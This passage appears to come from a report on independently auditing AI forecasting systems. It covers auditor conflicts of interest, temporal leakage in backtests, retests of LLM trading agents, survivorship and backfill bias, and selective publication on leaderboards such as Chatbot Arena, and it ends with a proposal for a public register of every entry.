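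### Who pays the scorekeepers, and what else they sell

An auditor who depends on the company's money or goodwill may soften a bad result even if nobody asks. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's payment should never depend on the findings, but add that this is not enough, since the auditor may still hope for more work. The organizations that now score AI forecasters have several such interests.

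Metaculus became a public benefit corporation in 2022 and said its charter now included increasing public access to forecasts (Metaculus, 2022). Metaculus' *Work With Us* also offers companies custom evaluations of their forecasting bots, covering the questions, scoring, resolution and prompt optimization. A company could therefore pay Metaculus both to improve its bot and to grade it. Nothing suggests that Metaculus has favored a client, but financial auditors face restrictions on selling other services to the companies they audit, and similar restrictions would make sense for auditors of AI forecasting systems.

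Metaculus ranks models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and says those companies pay the model costs of entrants in its seasonal bot tournament. It also sells the work of its professional forecasters, and has supplied their forecasts of respiratory disease to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The same professionals are the human standard in its contests with bots, so Metaculus benefits commercially when they win. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* says they have won every season so far. That claim helps Metaculus sell their work, but Metaculus also published figures that weaken it. Its fuller report on the spring season puts the professionals' lead at 1.25 points per question and says two equally good teams would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time.

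Philip Tetlock is chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, according to the institute's *About FRI*. He also co-founded Good Judgment, which sells the work of the superforecasters against whom ForecastBench measures AI. In July 2026 the institute annoyed Good Judgment by announcing that AI had caught up with the superforecasters, although this connection might have made it reluctant to do so.

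Much of the institute's money comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which awarded it $10.08 million over three years in February 2025 for research on forecasting and separately gave it $100,000 for work on a benchmark for language models. The same funder has given Metaculus three grants, of $5.5 million, $3 million and $2.75 million. It also gave $356,000 to FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, for research on writing forecast questions automatically, according to Longterm Wiki's *FutureSearch — Forecasting Question Automation*. Dependence on this funder seems a greater danger than bias, because the two main public records of AI forecasts could both be at risk if it lost interest in forecasting.

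Good Judgment competes directly with the AI systems. In *Forecasting Services*, it advertises subscriptions, custom forecasts and training, and says its network of nearly 200 superforecasters beats all head-to-head competitors. The company says AI has not equaled these forecasters in its client work, but it admits that the sample is small, and outsiders cannot check it. Good Judgment also uses AI for tasks from writing questions to writing reports.

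Its criticism of ForecastBench's questions still deserves attention, because readers can check the examples. One example is whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which few government or business clients need to know. Good Judgment would take questions from people with decisions to make. ForecastBench collects its questions automatically, and Epoch AI notes that some come from Metaculus. Automatic selection makes it hard to favor a particular system. An auditor could keep that advantage and get more useful questions by asking many customers for suggestions and choosing among them at random.

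### Who may publish, and who keeps the archive

Metaculus offers its clients private as well as public tournaments, so a company could announce only the ones it won. An independent audit therefore needs a contract, signed before the first forecast, that lets the auditor publish every result on a fixed date. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators of AI usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that companies can influence what the evaluators test and publish. Evaluators also know that they may lose access to the next model after an unwelcome report. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and have its objections recorded, which is fair as long as the company cannot block publication.

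The archive must also survive the auditor, and Hulbert's nearly didn't. Metaculus's code is public, and Metaculus mentions copies that others host, so another organization could take over the software, but it would still need the questions, forecasts and outcomes. An auditor should regularly deposit these with at least two other institutions, such as university libraries, and name a successor to resolve any open questions. It should also set money aside for that work, since a ten-year question may outlast several grants.

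### What the new audit proposals can contribute

Most recent proposals for auditing AI concern safety and security rather than forecast accuracy. One of the most detailed is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI and a co-founder of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that aims to make outside audits of leading AI companies effective and universal. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies.

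Brundage and colleagues want audit certificates to lapse when the system changes significantly. In a track record audit, only claims about the current system should lapse. The old forecasts stay in the record under the version that made them. Brundage and colleagues also recommend fixing the rules in advance, which matters even more in an audit that lasts for years because the auditor has many more chances to change them.

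Their rules on conflicts of interest also carry over. Lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, and people who moved between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before working on an audit. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of their income. An auditor of AI forecasting systems would find that limit hard to meet, since with five equal clients it would get 20 percent of its income from each.

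Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's test questions, since a model that had learned the answers would make the test useless. This secrecy is unnecessary for live forecast questions, which the auditor can publish because there are no answers to learn yet.

An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no auditor relies on the company it is assessing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, would help start the fund. Someone independent of the companies would need to decide who gets the money, because otherwise the companies would still choose their auditors as a group. In its 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum supports third-party assessments "where appropriate", which gives its members considerable discretion over when to have them.

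Governments have begun to set rules for auditors. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published guidance for third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). California followed in September with laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A registry could help buyers identify auditors, but being listed would not show that an auditor knows how to score forecasts.

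The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluators still find it very hard to build tests that measure what they intend. Forecasts are easier to test because events eventually settle most questions, but the auditor still has to choose questions that matter to customers.

On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor of forecasts would need a term of several years, because a company that could replace its auditor every year could do so just before the long-range questions resolved. Where a company sells forecasts to the public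 and its terms permit an audit, the auditor can buy ordinary accounts and start recording the forecasts, even if the company has not invited it or agreed to pay.

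## Why backtests cannot replace a live record

A developer who has rewritten a forecasting system's prompt can backtest the new version on a thousand of last year's questions and have a score by the next morning, while live questions would take months or years to resolve. A backtest can also cover rare events such as market crashes, and the developer can repeat it whenever a new model comes out.

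A backtest score is meaningful only if the system had no information from after the supposed date of its forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) calls violations of this condition temporal leakage and finds that even careful testers struggle to prevent it.

### How later information gets in

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a tester collecting questions with known answers in 2025 could include this one only because she had died. A system that knows the year of the test can therefore answer no without forecasting anything. Paleka and colleagues found a similar flaw in at least 3.8 percent of the questions in a set by Danny Halawi and colleagues, and in at least 10 percent of those in a newer set called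 PROPHET.

Questions written from old news articles can be worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One set asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask in October. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on questions from this set, without giving it any news, and it answered about 80 percent of new ones correctly. The paper's main text gives that figure for yes-or-no questions, but its appendix gives it for questions with four options. The model got 55 percent of Metaculus questions right, where guessing gets 50.

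Search tools are another source of leaks. Most search engines let a user exclude pages published after a given date, but the dates are unreliable. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One page was dated January 14 but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Publishers often update a page without changing its date, and sidebars show current news. The ranking of correctly dated pages can also reveal later events. A search for Wuhan limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, probably because the ranking reflected what people searched for during the pandemic.

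Estimates of the damage from leaks differ. The investment firm Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster runs several searching agents on each question and combines their forecasts. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) checked 502 of the system's search responses by hand and estimated that about 1.65 percent of all results contained leaked information. When they removed everything an automatic check had flagged, the system's Brier score barely changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

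Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much leaked information influenced the forecasts. They split each model's written explanation into single claims, reran the model with different subsets to see how far each claim moved the forecast, and looked up when each claim had become public. All 827 questions resolved after the three models' training had ended, so the models could not remember the answers. Even with date-limited search, leaked claims accounted for 17 to 19 percent of the claims' influence on the forecasts, compared with less than 1 percent without search. The two teams' results are hard to compare because they used different systems, but a page that reveals the outcome can affect a forecast far more than an ordinary page.

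A model may also have learned about the test period in training. Companies publish a training data cutoff mainly to warn users where a model's knowledge ends, and the data can include some later material. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and responded that it had no knowledge of any meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues gave it a prompt saying its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. They could not confirm this as a leak, because newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October and the date could have been a guess. The safest rule is to use only events after the model's release, because they cannot have been in its training data.

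Models can memorize a great deal about events well before their training cutoff. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always naming the more common direction. A trading backtest on 2022 would partly measure that memorization.

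Finally, developers can leak a test's answers into their system by choosing whichever version did best on that test. FinMem, a trading agent built on a language model, has a setting for how much risk it takes. According to *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), FinMem's developers chose the setting that earned the most during the test period itself. Combining four prompts with three memory settings, for example, makes 12 versions, and the best one's score will be partly due to luck. Statistics can correct for this only if the developer has kept a record of every version tried.

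Alur and colleagues avoided part of this problem. Language models tend to hedge, so AIA Forecaster pushes its forecasts toward 0 or 100 percent, and the team based the size of that adjustment on earlier research instead of tuning it to their own questions. But they also compared several ways of combining forecasts on the same 498 questions they used for their headline result.

Testing on a single period also rewards bold guesses. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain had about an even chance of doing very well on all of them. A developer who tests twenty systems on that one year may well pick one that guessed right over one whose probabilities reflected the uncertainty. Paleka and colleagues recommend several separate test periods with different starting dates. They have no proof that leakage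 inflated any particular published result, but they argue that it could have, so a backtest alone is not enough to rely on.

### When others retested trading agents

FinMem's developers reported a gain of 23.3 percent on Microsoft shares between October 6, 2022 and April 10, 2023. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, reran the agent over the same dates in their testing framework, FINSABER. With GPT-4o-mini, FinMem lost 7.1 percent. With the larger GPT-4o, it gained 12.8 percent, less than the 21.2 percent an investor would have made by holding the shares. On Tesla, FinMem made money with both models while the shares fell, but its gains were far below the 61.8 percent its developers had reported.

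*Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen and Pham, 2026) mistakenly attributes an even worse figure for Microsoft to FINSABER, saying that FinMem's gain became a loss of 22 percent when FINSABER retested it. Li and colleagues did not run that test but took the number from the paper on FinCon, a newer trading agent, and it covers a period two months longer. An auditor who relies on a retest should check who ran it and which dates it covers.

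Li and colleagues also extended the tests to cover 2004 to 2024. They chose shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, so the tests included companies that later disappeared. With five randomly chosen companies at a time, FinMem lost 0.1 percent a year and a similar agent, FinAgent, gained 4.5 percent, while holding the same shares gained 6.7 percent. On shares that had recently been rising, FinAgent gained 14.0 percent a year against 9.9 percent for holding, although its average Sharpe ratio was lower. The models had probably read about many of these years in training, which should have helped them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about today's models. But they do show that six months of trading in a few famous shares supports few conclusions.

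Most published tests are about that short. In November 2026 Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of trading agents against six criteria:

- whether each piece of information was available when the agent used it
- whether the model could remember the test period
- how the researchers chose the shares or other assets
- whether they counted trading costs
- how they chose the agent's settings, and how much repeated runs differed
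- whether they reported results for more than one kind of market

The review made 108 judgments across six criteria, 88 of them applicable. No study fully met any of the first five criteria. Four studies met the sixth according to the review's text, but six did according to its table. Of the 16 studies for which the model's memory mattered, 11 gave no information about it. Of the ten studies that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

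The agent CryptoTrade may have been tested on assets chosen with hindsight. Its developers justified their choice of cryptocurrencies by market values from June 2, 2024, but their main tests covered 2023. If they did choose that way, they already knew which coins would still be prominent a year later. Backtests that leave out costs can also overstate performance. When another team reran the agent TradingAgents on five shares for a year, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after. Xu and colleagues picked the 18 studies for their variety, so the counts do not describe the whole field. A study that leaves out details may still have a correct result, but a buyer cannot tell whether it does.

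Wang designed a benchmark, also from November 2026, to close these gaps. It replays the American stock market's crash and rebound in 2020, its fall in 2022, and its rise in 2026. Agents see a headline only after the minute it was published, and their orders go through at the next day's opening price. To look for leaks, the software replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then checks whether everything the agent saw up to that day is unchanged. Wang planted 48 leaks, and this check caught all of them when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions.

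The exact time of publication matters. Many backtests record only the date of a headline, not the time, so an agent trading at the 4 p.m. close already has that evening's news. Wang tested a simple rule: buy a share after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. The rule gained 0.32 percent per trade with calendar dates but lost 0.07 percent with the real publication times. The same leak did not measurably help the AI agents, so testers can't assume that every leak inflates every result.

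In 91 runs of six models, no agent earned a statistically significant abnormal return (alpha). After Wang adjusted for the risks they took, the agents fell short by an average of 2.3 percent a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one backtest is not enough to rank most models. The benchmark could still have missed some skill, because a single year of returns is enough to detect only an abnormal return of about 14 percent or more, and the models were small or mid-sized.

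### What backtests do well

Leaks do less harm when a developer compares two versions of a system on the same questions. If both versions benefit about equally, the better one still scores higher. Paleka and colleagues accept this but warn that one version may benefit more from the leaks than the other.

AIA Forecaster shows that a finding from a backtest can also hold in live forecasting. In its backtest, the system scored 0.1076 on the 498 ForecastBench questions, statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' 0.1110. On a harder set of 322 prediction-market questions, each asked at five dates, it scored 0.1258, worse than the market price's 0.1106. The backtest also suggested that letting the models search was worthwhile, since the best kind of search improved the score from 0.1230 to 0.1140 before the final corrections.

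Alur and colleagues then ran the system on open prediction markets from August 15 to 21, 2025, when nobody could know the outcomes. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Answering fifty-fifty on every market would have scored 0.25. The live test showed a much larger benefit from search than the backtest had.

The market price scored 0.1111 on the same 64 questions, slightly worse than AIA Forecaster, but the sample is too small to show which is more accurate. None of these forecasts extended more than 11 days ahead. They are good evidence that the system works on short-term questions, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would forecast next year.

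### Measuring the leakage

Testers often look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier events, they suspect that it memorized the outcomes. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorized an answer. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the older questions. A model's information is more current near its cutoff than a year later, so its forecasts get worse with time even without memorization. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone cannot distinguish this decline from leakage, no matter how many questions the tester adds.

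Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a score a lot. Suppose a system without that memory would forecast 40 percent for an event that then happens, for a Brier score of (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100 percent, to 70, the score falls by three quarters, to (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth shrinks the error by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). For a given *w*, the score improves most where the forecast without memory was furthest off, so leakage does the most to hide a system's worst forecasts.

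One of the two methods Zhang and Stadie propose for estimating leakage looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's training cutoff. Accuracy that comes from forecasting skill should decline gradually, while memory of outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden drop suggests leakage. This method works only if the cutoff date is right, and it measures leakage near that date, which may differ from leakage a year earlier.

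The other method uses a second model that cannot have seen the answers and subtracts its change in Brier score from the suspect model's. If the suspect model's score worsens by 0.08 after its training cutoff and the clean model's by 0.05 on the same questions, the estimated leakage is 0.03, which the tester adds to the suspect model's pre-cutoff score. This works only if both models' accuracy would decline at the same rate without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo for the comparison, leakage appeared larger than with a well-matched model.

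One test of methods for estimating leakage used two copies of a model trained on the same documents, except that one copy's documents revealed the outcomes of forecast questions. The estimated leakage was close to zero for questions whose outcomes were left out and rose steadily with the number of documents that revealed the outcome.

They then examined commercial models and found one clear sign of leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over earlier models was 0.078 Brier points larger just before its December 2025 cutoff than just after. The earlier models' forecasts came from ForecastBench's archive of live forecasts, so the researchers needed a live record to find this sign of leakage in a backtest.

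The tests found no significant leakage in several other models, but those models may still have leakage because the tests could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.05 to 0.11 Brier points. AIA Forecaster's lead over the superforecasters in its backtest was 0.0034, so such a test could have missed a leak more than ten times that size. Both methods also test only for what the model remembers from training, not for leaks through search, badly chosen questions, or a developer's choice of the best version.

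For search, Zhang and colleagues built a filter that checks the date of every claim in a model's explanation and lets the final forecast use only claims that pass. It cut the leaked share from 17–19 percent to about 3–4 percent and slightly reduced accuracy on older questions. The filter and the measurement of leakage check claims in much the same way, so they may miss the same leaks. Neither can detect a memory that influences the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

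### How an auditor can use a backtest

An auditor can use a backtest to decide which systems to test live, but should keep backtest results out of the track record, as GIPS requires of investment firms.

If a company wants its backtest in the audit report, the auditor should rerun it on questions the company has not seen. The company first commits to one version of the system and discloses how many others it tried. The auditor then uses a written rule to select questions about events after the model's release, keeping only those whose answers would be known by now whatever happened. For searches, the auditor supplies a news archive saved at the time, so the system cannot see later edits. The auditor should report the result under its own heading, with the dates, the number of questions and the longest forecast horizon.

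The auditor can also treat the backtest as a prediction about the live record. If a system scored 0.11 in its backtest and scores 0.17 on similar live questions a year later, either the questions became harder or information about the outcomes leaked into the backtest. The auditor can test the first explanation by checking whether the baseline's score also got worse.

For a model released today, a clean test of two-year forecasts will take two years, the same as a live record. An auditor can backtest such forecasts cleanly only on a model released at least two years ago, because a newer one may have learned in training what happened during those two years. Researchers can train special models on text from before a chosen date, but customers don't use those models.

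## Counting the systems that disappeared

An audit that scores every forecast in its record correctly can still give a false picture of AI forecasting if the systems that failed are missing from the record. Researchers who study investment funds have found several ways this happens. When a failed fund closes, the database drops it. A fund with good past returns joins a database late and adds those returns to it, which is called backfill. A company starts several funds privately and opens only the most successful to the public, which is called incubation. Anyone with many results can publish only the best one. An AI company can do all of this faster and more cheaply than a fund company.

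### Funds that closed

For *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues collected monthly returns for 2,071 American share funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end of 1995, 725 had disappeared, most by merging into another fund or liquidating. The funds that disappeared had returned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors.

A database that kept only surviving funds would overstate the average return, and the error would grow with the length of the record. The error averaged 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year records, 0.37 in five-year records and about 1 in records longer than 15 years. Funds usually close after several bad years, so a list of today's funds still includes many of last year's losers but few of the losers from ten years ago. More recent data show the same bias. Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* gives the median abnormal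 return of American share funds from 1991 to 2020 as −0.84 percent a year among survivors and −1.44 percent among all funds.

Failing funds are often merged into other funds, leaving their investors with shares in the new fund. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) tracked the funds that existed at the end of 1976 and used the terms of each merger to calculate the return to the merged fund's investors. When an AI company merges one product into another, an auditor can similarly record what the old product's customers receive from then on.

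Leaving out the failures doesn't always make the average result look better. Graham and Harvey (1994), in *Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations*, studied 237 newsletters, of which only 13 lasted from June 1980 to December 1992. When they kept only newsletters with more than four years of advice, the average return fell only from 10.9 to 10.7 percent a year, because the best and the worst had both tended to be short-lived. Handy and Meksi (2025), in *Blinded by Bias*, also found significant closure rates even among the largest and most successful managers of futures funds.

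Adding the failures back into the record creates a smaller problem. A fund that has a run of bad luck may close before its luck evens out, so its average return understates its manager's ability. CFA Institute (2013) summarized research on this "reverse survivorship bias", which one estimate puts at 0.43 percentage points. For the same reason, if a maker withdrew its bot after six bad weeks, those weeks are weak evidence that the bot was bad.

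Researchers who test language models on financial tasks rarely discuss survivorship bias. Kong, Lee and colleagues reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 for *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) and found that only two (1.2 percent) mentioned it. They also point out that test questions can leave out failures. Companies that fail quietly get little press, so a program that writes questions from old news seldom asks about them, and a system that would have missed those bankruptcies loses no points.

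### How closures can make luck look like skill

Closures can also make past winners seem to keep winning. Suppose 100 steady funds earn 5 percent every year, while 100 volatile funds earn either 25 percent or −15 percent with equal chances, which also averages 5 percent. Any fund that loses more than 10 percent in a year closes. After two years, all the steady funds remain, along with about 25 volatile ones that earned 25 percent twice. In a database of only the surviving funds, the first year's winners won again in the second. An investor who bought them for the third year could still expect only 5 percent.

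Brown and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that this effect could be strong enough to explain the evidence at the time that good funds stay good. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser (1997), in *The J-Shape of Performance Persistence Given Survivorship Bias*, repeated the simulation with 600 equally good funds and removed the worst tenth each year, which left 393 after four years. The better half of the survivors tended to outperform the other half again.

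When the simulated funds were split into eight groups instead of two, later performance followed a J shape, falling from the lowest group to the middle ones and then rising toward the top. The funds near the bottom were mostly volatile, and those that survived the following year had usually done well in it. Real funds showed an almost steady rise, so Hendricks and colleagues concluded that the funds' short-run persistence was genuine.

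The loss of closed funds from a database can also make performance look less persistent than it is. If funds close only after several bad years, the database loses mainly those that did badly repeatedly and keeps those that did badly and then recovered. Carhart and colleagues found weaker persistence among surviving funds than among all funds. AI makers can withdraw a bot after a single bad season, which is closer to the rule that makes performance look more persistent than it is. An auditor should record when and why each system left, because the direction of the error depends on it.

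### Histories added after a good start

A hedge fund manager can run a fund for two years without reporting to a database, join one if the returns were good, and add those two years to the record. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, found that about 40 percent of the monthly returns in two large databases dated from before the fund had joined. The median fund added 16 months of earlier returns, and about one in ten added more than six years.

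In one of the databases, TASS, the average return was 10.16 percent a year with the backfilled returns and 5.66 percent without them. Researchers had commonly deleted each fund's first 12 or 24 months to correct for backfill, but deleting 24 months lowered the average only to 8.82 percent because many of the backfilled histories were much longer. Backfill had also produced the false finding that small funds earn about 3 percentage points a year more than large ones, because funds are usually small before they join a database, which is also when their reported returns are best.

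Backfill makes a past year look better as time goes on. In the 2006 copy of TASS, 6 percent of the returns for 2005 were backfilled. By 2016 the share had risen to 41 percent, because funds had kept joining and adding their histories.

The remedy in *The Fix Is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2019), the published version of the study, is to delete all data from before the date a fund joined the database. That works only if the date was recorded. TASS stopped recording it in March 2011, and a researcher's software could easily read the blank as meaning no backfill, which would have given an average return of 7.03 percent.

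When an AI company joins an audit, the auditor should leave its earlier forecasts out of the track record, even if published hashes prove when it made them. The company may have joined only because those forecasts turned out well, and hashes can't correct for that.

### Funds that companies test in private

Fund companies incubate new funds with their own money before opening them to the public. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation outperformed other funds by 3.5 percent, after adjusting for risk. The advantage disappeared once the public could invest.

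Companies incubated almost a quarter of the new funds from 1996 to 2005 that Evans studied, according to the Darden School of Business, where he teaches. One firm started about a dozen funds and heavily publicized one that had earned 30 percent. Investors put more than $2 billion into it, but its later results were mediocre.

Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the funds companies released had done badly in incubation, often in categories that were attracting a lot of money. The law article *Star Creation* reports that some companies subsidize funds during incubation and stop when the public can buy them. An AI company could similarly give a trial system more searches and computing time than it later gives customers.

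### The best of twenty

Suppose a company runs 20 equally good forecasting systems, each with a true Brier score of 0.170. After several hundred questions, each system's measured score still has a standard error of 0.010. The company publishes only the best measured score.

A single system has about a 7 percent chance of scoring at least 1.5 standard errors better than its true level. With 20 independent systems, the chance that at least one does so is about 75 percent. The best score of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors better than that system's true level, so the company can expect to publish a score of about 0.151. On new questions, the same system will score 0.170 on average.

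For *N* independent systems with normally distributed errors, the expected advantage, in standard errors, is the integral of *z N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1)* over all *z*, where *φ* is the bell curve and *Φ(z)* is the probability that a single system's error is below *z*.

Real AI systems aren't independent, because many use the same underlying models and read the same news. If one misjudges an election, the others probably will too. The company gains only from luck that differs between its systems, so if the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the company's advantage is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*).

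| Systems tried | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.01 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the company could expect to publish a score of about 0.162 instead of 0.151. That is still a useful advantage on a leaderboard where the top systems have similar scores.

If some of the systems are better than others, picking the top scorer also tends to find a better system. When differences in true quality spread the scores of independent systems as much as luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the group's average is real. A buyer can't work out that share from the winning score alone, and needs either the other 19 scores or the winner's results on new questions.

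### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same request, asks which is better, and rates the models from the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only one. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4.

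Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to measure the effect of luck. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best rating by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper lists a gain of 100 points from testing ten.

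Arena disputed much of this. It said that any company could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that it had published this policy in March 2024. It also said the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Arena calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in.

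Arena is right that the difference between the two copies could be due to chance, but a company that publishes the best of many entries benefits from that kind of chance. Each copy's rating had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of 20 identical, independent copies would gain about 20 points from luck. More votes would reduce the standard error and therefore the gain, which fits Arena's lower figure. The 50-point simulation used versions that differed in quality, so some of its gain came from finding a better model.

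The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address unpublished scores. Arena had answered that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. That prevents a company from advertising one version's score while releasing another, but readers still don't learn how the other 26 versions scored. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

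Arena says it will mark retired models. It also says that if a company has tested more than ten versions at once, it will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had found that Arena, without announcing it, had almost stopped showing users 205 of 243 public models, while its official list of retired models contained 47. Many AI models are retired because newer ones have replaced them, so the missing ones aren't necessarily failures. But when so many are missing, readers can learn little about a company's past work from a list of current models.

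### From $35 to $2 million

At a 2026 conference on prediction markets, the founder of an AI forecasting company told Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another company's founder said his system was beating the stock market by 25 percent. Alexander believes them both.

Someone without any skill who makes only fair bets has at most one chance in about 57,000 of turning $35 into $2 million. That makes luck a poor explanation if the founder was one of a hundred people who tried, but a reasonable one if tens of thousands did. Nobody at the conference could have known how many people had tried, because those whose bots lost their $35 rarely report it at conferences. Steady profits from thousands of small bets would be much better evidence of skill than a few winning long shots, and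 AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. An auditor would need the full history of every account the founder had used, including any that had run out of money.

The gain may well be real, but it is a poor predictor of future profits. When the blog's author asked whether the system could repeat the gain, the founder said no, because the system had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

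Public tournaments make it easier to see a system's bad results alongside its good ones. A bot from Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi claim, finished third in one season's Metaculus Cup and was about fortieth partway through the next. Preseen also won a Metaculus tournament on financial questions. An advertisement that mentioned only the third place and the win would be accurate but would give buyers far too high an opinion of the bot.

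### A register of every entry

The auditor can prevent much of this by keeping a public register and requiring makers to list each system before its first forecast. Each listing gives the maker, the date, and whether the system is a trial or a product. Forecasts made before that date don't count, which removes backfill. The firm that supplied Graham and Harvey's data used a similar method. It added each newsletter on the day the first issue arrived in the mail and deleted nothing when a newsletter closed.

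The auditor should number the entries consecutively, so that a deletion leaves a visible gap. A maker that wants to stay anonymous can use a code instead of a name, as long as it uses the same code for all its entries. Otherwise nobody could tell whether ten of the 527 systems on ForecastBench came from ten makers or one.

Scores stay public after a maker withdraws a system. Singh and colleagues recommend this for private tests too, along with a limit of perhaps three versions per company at a time. Even under that limit, a company that replaces its three versions every month will have tried 36 in a year. The auditor could keep trial scores sealed until the maker launches or advertises any of its systems, and then publish them all. Makers could then experiment in private without hiding how many attempts they needed.

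The auditor also needs a rule for systems that stop forecasting, because their last results often go missing. Carhart and colleagues knew when 475 funds had closed, but lacked at least the last four months of returns for 93 of them. Suppose a bot answers 60 of a season's 100 questions, with a Brier score of 0.14, and then stops. Its existing forecasts stay in the record until their questions resolve, since customers may still be relying on them. For each of the 40 questions it skipped, the auditor enters a forecast of 50 percent, which scores 0.25 whatever the outcome. The season's score becomes 0.184, and the auditor publishes it beside the 0.14. Without this rule, a maker could stop a lucky bot at its peak and advertise 0.14 indefinitely. Once the season ends, the auditor marks the bot as withdrawn and adds no further scores.

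Grouping results by maker shows whether a good entry is typical of that maker's systems. Graham and Harvey's data included seven newsletters from one publisher, Bob Nurock. One gained 22.5 percent a year and another lost 11.8 percent. For the company with 20 equally good systems, the register would show the best score (about 0.151), the average score (about 0.170) and the number of systems (20). Investment firms use similar composites. An average that includes every rough draft could be unfair to a maker that experiments a lot, so such a maker can name one entry as its official system. The auditor then reports that system's forecasts from that day on separately.

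### What the register cannot see

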